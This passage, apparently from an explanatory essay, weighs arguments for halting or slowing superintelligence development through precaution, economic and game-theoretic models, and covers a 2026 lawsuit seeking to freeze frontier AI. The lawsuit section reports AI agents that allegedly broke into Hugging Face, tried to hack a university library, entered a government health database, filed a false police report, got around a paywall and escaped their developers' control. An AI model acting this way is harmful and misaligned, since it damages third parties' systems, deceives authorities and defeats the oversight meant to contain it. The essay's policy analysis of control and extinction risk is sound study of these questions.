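None of these proposals needs a rule that ignores probability, but some of their supporters use one. Stephen Gardiner gives the most careful defence of such a rule, a restricted version of maximin. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he adapts conditions from the philosopher John Rawls, under which we should follow maximin only if we have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and would risk an unacceptable outcome by choosing anything else. He also requires the outcomes to be realistic, so that people can't settle a decision by inventing a disaster.

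AI comes close to meeting the rule's condition that probabilities be unreliable. Estimates of the probability of extinction range from a fraction of one per cent to nearly 100%, and Hinton calls them guesses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose restrictions because the estimates are unreliable, but their argument helps show that AI meets a condition for the rule that would impose those restrictions. People who want a halt because the risk is 10% undercut that condition by relying on a probability. If they trust the figure, they should use it to weigh the costs and benefits. Otherwise, they shouldn't base their argument on it.

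Extinction is unacceptable, but whether it is a realistic outcome is more disputed. The International AI Safety Report found in 2026 that current systems couldn't cause a loss of control on that scale. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had the sort of fault that would be dangerous in a much more capable system, and people are trying to build one. There is therefore more evidence for this danger than for a disaster that is merely imaginable, though the evidence doesn't show how likely it is.

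The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Someone with an incurable disease may care about little except what AI might add to the minimum. A supporter of the draft agreement can answer that the minimum is fairly good, because people would keep today's AI and medicine would keep improving without superintelligence. That answer is more persuasive to a healthy person in a rich country than to someone who is dying or very poor.

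A halt must also guarantee the minimum. If other countries keep building superintelligence, the worst outcome of halting is also extinction, and maximin no longer favours halting. So AI meets Gardiner's conditions only if everyone stops and people place a fairly low value on what superintelligence could bring, which means the calculation has to include the benefits.

### Growth against extinction

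The economist Charles Jones worked out how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), each year of using AI makes everyone 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of extinction. People choose how many years to use it before stopping for good, and the economy doesn't grow without it. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year.

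Running AI for one more year therefore adds 10% to consumption, while an annual risk δ puts at stake something worth six times consumption. It is worth starting if

0.10 > 6δ,

so the cut-off is about 1.7% a year. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is a little over 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. At the bottom of his range, people in this model would start.

People wouldn't keep accepting the risk forever, because as they get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How soon they should stop depends on a number economists call γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. When it is 2 or more, no amount of money can raise well-being above a fixed ceiling.

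| γ | Stop after | Income by then | Total extinction risk accepted | Largest one-off risk worth taking for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times higher | 33% | Anything short of certainty |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% higher | 4.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% higher | 2.4% | 8% |

The enormous range comes entirely from one assumption about the value of money. Anyone who expects AI mainly to make people richer, but thinks wealth has a limited effect on well-being, has good reason to stop early even under optimistic growth forecasts.

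Jones found that people should accept a much higher risk of dying if AI also makes them live longer, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does as people get richer. Suppose 1% of people die each year, AI would halve that rate, and people value each future year 1% less than the one before. A life is then worth as much as 50 present years without AI and about 67 with it. For the longer life alone, people should accept a one-off risk of up to 25%.

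### Bostrom on timing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the worry about AI, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that building superintelligence should not be compared to Russian roulette. He thinks it is more like a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will eventually die.

His simplest calculation counts only people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing, and people then died only as often as healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries do now, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Building it would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below

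1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Few supporters of a halt want it never to be built, so he also considers waiting while safety improves. He concludes that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly until superintelligence is within reach and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

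A rough calculation shows what length of delay his approach allows. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose superintelligence, if it went well, would save everyone still alive at the time. Building it now with a 10% risk would save 90% of the people alive today. Waiting until the risk had fallen to zero would save more of them only if the wait was shorter than 14 years, because by then about 10% would have died anyway. With Irving's 50%, the limit would be about 92 years. (These limits are somewhat generous, because today's population would age and die faster as the wait went on.)

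Amodei's extra year or two passes this test easily if it reduces the risk appreciably. About 1.5% of the people alive now would die during a two-year wait, so the wait is worthwhile if it cuts a 10% risk to 8%. A three-decade ban fails the test when the risk is 10%, even if it removes the risk completely. Scher and colleagues' claim that a 10% risk is enough to justify a ban therefore doesn't hold for someone who counts only existing people and shares Bostrom's hopes for medicine.

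Both assumptions are large. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would end ageing, and if it added only ten healthy years to each life, Bostrom's cut-off would drop from 97% to 20%.

### Counting future generations

Future people gain nothing from getting superintelligence this decade rather than later, but they will never live if humanity dies out. If there will be a thousand times as many of them as there are people alive now, and a delay doesn't reduce their number, the safety gain needed to justify waiting falls about a thousandfold, for example from about 0.7 percentage points to 0.0007 for a one-year delay. Removing a 10% risk would then easily justify a ban of thirty years, or even three hundred.

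In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His two papers are consistent because they consider different groups of people.

Counting future generations changes the answer much less if the halt is permanent. In Jones's model, people who give up AI give it up for good, so their descendants miss the extra wealth as well. Multiplying the number of people raises the gain and the loss equally, so the cut-off doesn't move. Counting future generations does weaken the argument from longer lives. If the population stays the same size, halving the death rate also halves the number of births, so the total number of years people live doesn't change.

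Someone who gives future people substantial weight therefore has a strong case for a long delay and a weaker one for never building superintelligence. The October 2025 Statement fits that position well because it calls for a ban with conditions for lifting it.

### When rivals carry on

All these calculations assume that a halt removes the danger, or at least gives researchers time to reduce it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, it would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years. A lone American pause would use up the country's lead and give developers less time than Amodei thinks they need. It would also put someone else in the lead who might be less careful.

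Critics conclude that each country will keep racing whatever it thinks of the danger. After the October 2025 Statement, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, noted that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by over $53 billion. It argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel and colleagues). That is a fair objection to a unilateral moratorium, but the Statement calls for a general prohibition.

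Roussel and colleagues used game theory to ask when a state would join a moratorium out of self-interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses removes that danger but becomes less likely to win. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses C.

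For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following limits.

| | Race whatever the rival does | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1) | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7) | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, outcome harder to predict | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

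In the middle column, both states would rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to pause alone. Each therefore needs to know that the other has stopped, and diplomacy and inspection can provide that assurance. Anyone who thinks extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good falls in the last column and should pause even if the rival doesn't.

In the model, a joint pause is harder to secure when one state is ahead. Suppose the race is winner-takes-all, the leader would win 90% of the time if both states behaved alike, and C is 3. The leader should pause whatever the other state does. The other state should race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. It should join the pause only if C is above about 3.7, compared with 1.6 when the states are equal. This is a problem for Amodei, who wants the United States to keep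 its controls on chip exports while it seeks an agreement with China, because a larger American lead makes China harder to persuade even as it makes it easier for the United States to slow down.

Roussel and colleagues call the cautious choice in their model a moratorium, but a state that chooses it can still win, and does so safely. This is closer to careful development than to a decades-long ban on building anything. Their result supports an agreed slowdown at least as well as a halt. They also concede that competition still dominates. As evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, they cite public statements, polls and new safety institutes, although a government can set up an institute and continue racing.

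### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He considers a race that has already started, in which the loser gets almost nothing and a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally. In simplified form, let V be the value of winning, D the cost of catastrophe and p its probability, whoever finishes first. Then

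- finishing first is worth (1 − p)V − pD
- waiting while the rival finishes first is worth −pD.

The difference is (1 − p)V, which does not depend on D, so a worse catastrophe gives neither side a reason to wait. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which both sides rush ahead despite an expected loss, and shows that this region grows as D increases. He expects that smaller disasters would not deter them either.

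The cancellation requires p to be the same whether or not one side holds back. If holding back lowers p by r, it saves rD, and racing is better only while (1 − p)V exceeds rD. With the figures used earlier for a single company, the limit on r is again about 0.9 percentage points. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state's restraint makes the world safer, while Tan assumes that it doesn't. Tan says his result differs from that of an earlier RAND Corporation model, in which cooperation can be stable, because RAND's players choose before the race begins.

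Events since July don't fully fit either model. Tan expects small disasters to change nothing, yet the Hugging Face break-in helped persuade the head of a leading company to ask for a slowdown, although nobody stopped. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and sharing the winnings so that coming second is less terrible. Liability can't be enforced after an extinction, as he acknowledges, so it would have to deter careless releases beforehand. Sharing the winnings has a clearer effect in both models, since a smaller prize for winning makes restraint more attractive.

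All these arguments depend on guesses about what governments would accept. A reader of Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* observed on LessWrong that the difficulty of enforcing a substantial slowdown seems about as hard to predict as the difficulty of avoiding misalignment. People who are uncertain about one should be wary of sounding sure about the other.

### The case against a ban

One can believe that superintelligence might kill everyone and still oppose a ban. A ban would have to hold in every country for decades, while better methods reduced the computing power a dangerous system needs. It would restrict careful developers the most. If it failed, the first to break it would probably be someone good at hiding from inspectors, who could use years of accumulated chips and ideas to make a sudden jump in capability. To delay such a breach, governments would have to monitor data centres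 and restrict research around the world, and some would abuse that power. About 60 million people would die each year during the ban, some from diseases AI could have cured. On this view, it is safer for the more careful developers to stay ahead, go slowly and learn from each system before they build the next.

Scher and colleagues accept some of this but think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism than their agreement would. They also think a ban is easier to enforce than it sounds, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips and only a few companies can make them. Even an imperfect ban could delay superintelligence by years.

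Amodei's alternative also depends on inspection and on China's cooperation. If governments can't reliably detect very large training runs, they will hardly be able to verify that developers are conducting them carefully. The objection that a ban is infeasible therefore also applies to a worldwide slowdown, but not to the steps Anthropic has taken alone.

The disagreement about safety is harder to settle. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence. These statements are compatible, since a company may expect to find a plan in time, but a promise to stop is worth little until outsiders know what evidence would make the company stop.

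Deciding when to lift a ban poses a similar problem, because scientists may never agree that superintelligence is safe while nobody is allowed to build one. The draft agreement would at least leave today's models in use, so researchers could continue the studies that Amodei wants more time for. Before lifting the ban, they would have to determine, among other things, whether their findings still apply to a far more capable system.

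## The 2026 lawsuit to freeze frontier AI

By November 2026, no government had banned superintelligence or set a binding limit on how fast companies could approach it. On 12 November, the American nonprofits Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They wanted the court to stop the companies from building new frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time.

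EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes an order that would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on the day of filing. It would also bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones. On that wording, existing products could stay on sale.

Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs come close to making the argument from acknowledged risk. They say the companies themselves put "intolerably high odds" on killing everyone, and conclude that "Defendants must be stopped". But they also say that independent experts support the companies' warnings, so they are using the evidence reading and have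 to show that the danger is real.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no court ruling on these allegations and no court filing by any defendant as of 13 November. No ruling seems to have followed by early December. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately answer reporters.

### Why the plaintiffs used a competition law

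No California statute forbids building superintelligence. The plaintiffs relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks some other law, but it can be "unfair" without doing so. Under one common test of unfairness, the judge weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. Private plaintiffs can get an injunction or their money back, but not damages.

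According to Bot Mutiny, the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful. Only two of them depend mainly on things that have already happened.

| Practice | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI | Forecasts |
| Developing human-level AI or superintelligence | Forecasts |
| Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks | Forecasts and company warnings |
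| Deploying systems that hack other people's computers | Recorded incidents |
| Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control | Recorded incidents |

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a claim from the same branch of law as the Seattle sanitarium case. They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

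### What the incidents can prove

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the plaintiffs' main example. They say that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part and that OpenAI found out only days later. They also list four smaller incidents. OpenAI's agents allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database. Anthropic's models allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts.

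The Hugging Face incident is more than an allegation. OpenAI acknowledged it, Hugging Face published its own findings, and outside researchers investigated (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*).

Judges are used to evidence like past intrusions, which have identifiable victims. Several similar intrusions also suggest that more will follow. But it isn't clear which law the companies broke. Computer-crime laws mostly punish people who break in knowingly, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A nuisance claim avoids that problem because a company can create a nuisance without intending harm. However, a public nuisance has to affect a considerable number of people, and the paywall incident in Georgia hardly did.

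The incidents also support a narrower order than the plaintiffs want. An injunction should go no further than necessary to prevent the harm the plaintiffs have proved. A judge convinced by all five incidents could order OpenAI and Anthropic to test their agents on isolated computers, watch them continuously and report any escape, without limiting how capable the next model may be. None of the incidents involved a model from Google, Meta or SpaceX, so they are weaker grounds for an order against those companies.

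The plaintiffs answer that today's systems are "the least capable they will ever be", so if developers can't contain these, they have little chance of containing better ones. This inference is reasonable, but it is about the future, and the incidents don't establish it without the forecasts.

### What the companies' warnings can prove

Besides Amodei's 25% figure, the plaintiffs quote Elon Musk on "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime.

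A plaintiff may normally use a company's own statements as evidence against it. Statements acknowledging the danger would help show that the companies knew about it, which makes it harder for them to call a later disaster unforeseeable. Knowledge of the risk is also part of recklessness and matters when a judge decides whether someone acted unreasonably. But it doesn't make a lawful activity unlawful, and no law forbids developing a product merely because its maker worries about it.

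The warnings also differ considerably in quality. Altman made his remark before OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so he could not have been speaking for the company. Mark Zuckerberg gave only a mild warning, acknowledging "many important concerns", including keeping humans in control of superintelligence. Amodei's estimate is an admission by Anthropic, not by Meta, so the plaintiffs would need independent experts to prove the same danger against a company that denies it.

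The most useful admission for the plaintiffs may be Anthropic's statement to prospective investors on 10 November that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. The statement gives no probability and isn't a forecast, since companies selling shares list remote dangers partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But judges prefer awarding money after the event to granting an injunction, unless money would be inadequate. Anthropic's warning that the damage might be uninsurable makes it hard to argue that victims could simply sue later.

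### What a judge needs before granting an injunction

Broadly, plaintiffs must show that they have standing to sue, that the defendant is committing a legal wrong, that harm is likely without a court order, and that the harm prevented outweighs the hardship the order would cause. A stated probability of catastrophe helps show some of these much more than others.

A risk of catastrophe does not give the plaintiffs standing, even if the developers acknowledge it. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property, and a danger shared equally by everyone has not yet caused such a loss. Walter Wagner's suit against the Large Hadron Collider failed in federal court partly because fear of future harm was not an injury. The nonprofits instead claim that they have already suffered a loss because they had to divert resources from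 other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), provided the organisation hadn't spent the money just to bring the lawsuit. The plaintiffs therefore have a fair chance of establishing standing where Wagner could not.

The probability of harm can help establish the legal wrong if the judge weighs harm against usefulness under the "unfair" test. This weighing resembles an expected-value calculation. However, California judges may decline cases under this law that would require them to settle complicated policy questions, and the companies will surely ask the judge to decline this one.

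It is harder to show that extinction is likely than that hacking is. Courts look for a realistic prospect of harm, and a 10% chance within a decade is not "likely" in the ordinary sense, even if it is far too high to accept. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline but not extinction. This makes legal sense because a lesser harm that has begun to happen is easier to prove.

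The figure fits best in the balance of hardships. Richard Posner, whose doubts about the Brookhaven collider came up earlier, wrote a formula for temporary injunctions as a federal appeals judge in 1986. A judge should freeze the defendant's conduct until trial if

P × H > (1 − P) × D,

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win the case, H is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses, and D is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants the order. P concerns the law, and the chance of catastrophe goes into H.

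Suppose the nonprofits have a 10% chance of winning, and count harm to the public on both sides. A two-year freeze that lowered the chance of extinction by half a percentage point would save about 41 million lives in expectation. If the delay led to a million deaths a year, D would be 2 million. The left side is then 4.1 million (10% of 41 million) and the right side 1.8 million (90% of 2 million), so the judge should grant the freeze even though the plaintiffs will probably lose. If the freeze lowered the risk by only 0.1 points, the left side would fall to 0.82 million and the judge should refuse. The decision therefore depends on how much the freeze would lower the risk, which nobody knows. An order that binds five American companies but no Chinese ones may not lower it by much.

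California judges don't use Posner's formula, but they weigh the same factors, and a strong showing of harm can make up for a weaker legal case. They still can't grant a temporary injunction unless the plaintiff has some possibility of winning at trial. Without that condition, a plaintiff could get an injunction against anything by alleging a large enough catastrophe, a version of the problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

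The wording of the order also poses a difficulty. A judge can punish a company for disobeying only if the company could tell what the order prohibited. The November 2025 draft treaty used amounts of computing, which inspectors can measure. The phrase "more capable" is much vaguer, since a new model may be better at mathematics and worse at hacking.

### The comparison with other industries

The plaintiffs write that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable" or has "the right to self-regulate". They are right that many dangerous industries need official permission, but legislatures imposed those requirements by law.

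| Product in the United States | Safety check before use | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New medicine | Regulator can block human trials and must approve sale | Acts of Congress, 1938 and 1962 |
| Nuclear power reactor | Permission to build and to operate | Act of Congress, 1954 |
| Airliner | Regulator certifies the design | Federal aviation law |
| Car | Maker certifies that it meets federal standards | Act of Congress, 1966 |

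Congress passed the 1938 drug law after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people. Until then, companies could sell a new drug without first showing the government that it was safe. A judge might have stopped one manufacturer from selling one poison, but would have had no authority to require every company to prove every new drug safe, and no staff to check the proof. The plaintiffs are asking for something closer to that broader requirement, so the comparison with the 1938 law is a weak argument in court, though it would be a strong one in a legislature.

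It is also somewhat overstated. Carmakers certify the safety of their own cars, though to standards the government wrote. A drug company may invent a compound and test it in the laboratory before the company needs permission to try it on people. Reactors are the closest parallel to what the plaintiffs want, because the owner needs permission before construction starts.

Hetzscholdt thinks the plaintiffs too readily treat incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. He argues that people use aircraft and medicines without being able to predict their behaviour completely. He has a point, since doctors prescribed some effective drugs for decades before anyone knew how they worked. But regulators approved those drugs on evidence from trials, and the plaintiffs can reply that the closest thing to a trial of AI agents ended with a break-in at another company.

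Legislatures have regulated AI, but much less than the plaintiffs want. In 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The companies can argue that lawmakers considered the danger and chose disclosure over a halt. That argument wouldn't settle the case, because a law can regulate an activity without permitting every form of it. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside safety checks but, as EconoTimes notes, has no mandatory timeline or sanction.

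### The states' lawsuits and the antitrust suit

State governments have asked for more limited orders. On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. In October eight other states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values.

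Both requests set a condition that the company could try to meet, so they are closer to a licensing rule than to a freeze. Attorneys general can usually sue on the public's behalf without showing that they have lost money themselves. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

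After Florida filed the lawsuit, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. That weakens the case for an urgent order against OpenAI, but the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

Companies that slow down together face a different legal risk. In September, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies' public agreement to "pace the frontier" illegally restrains competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.
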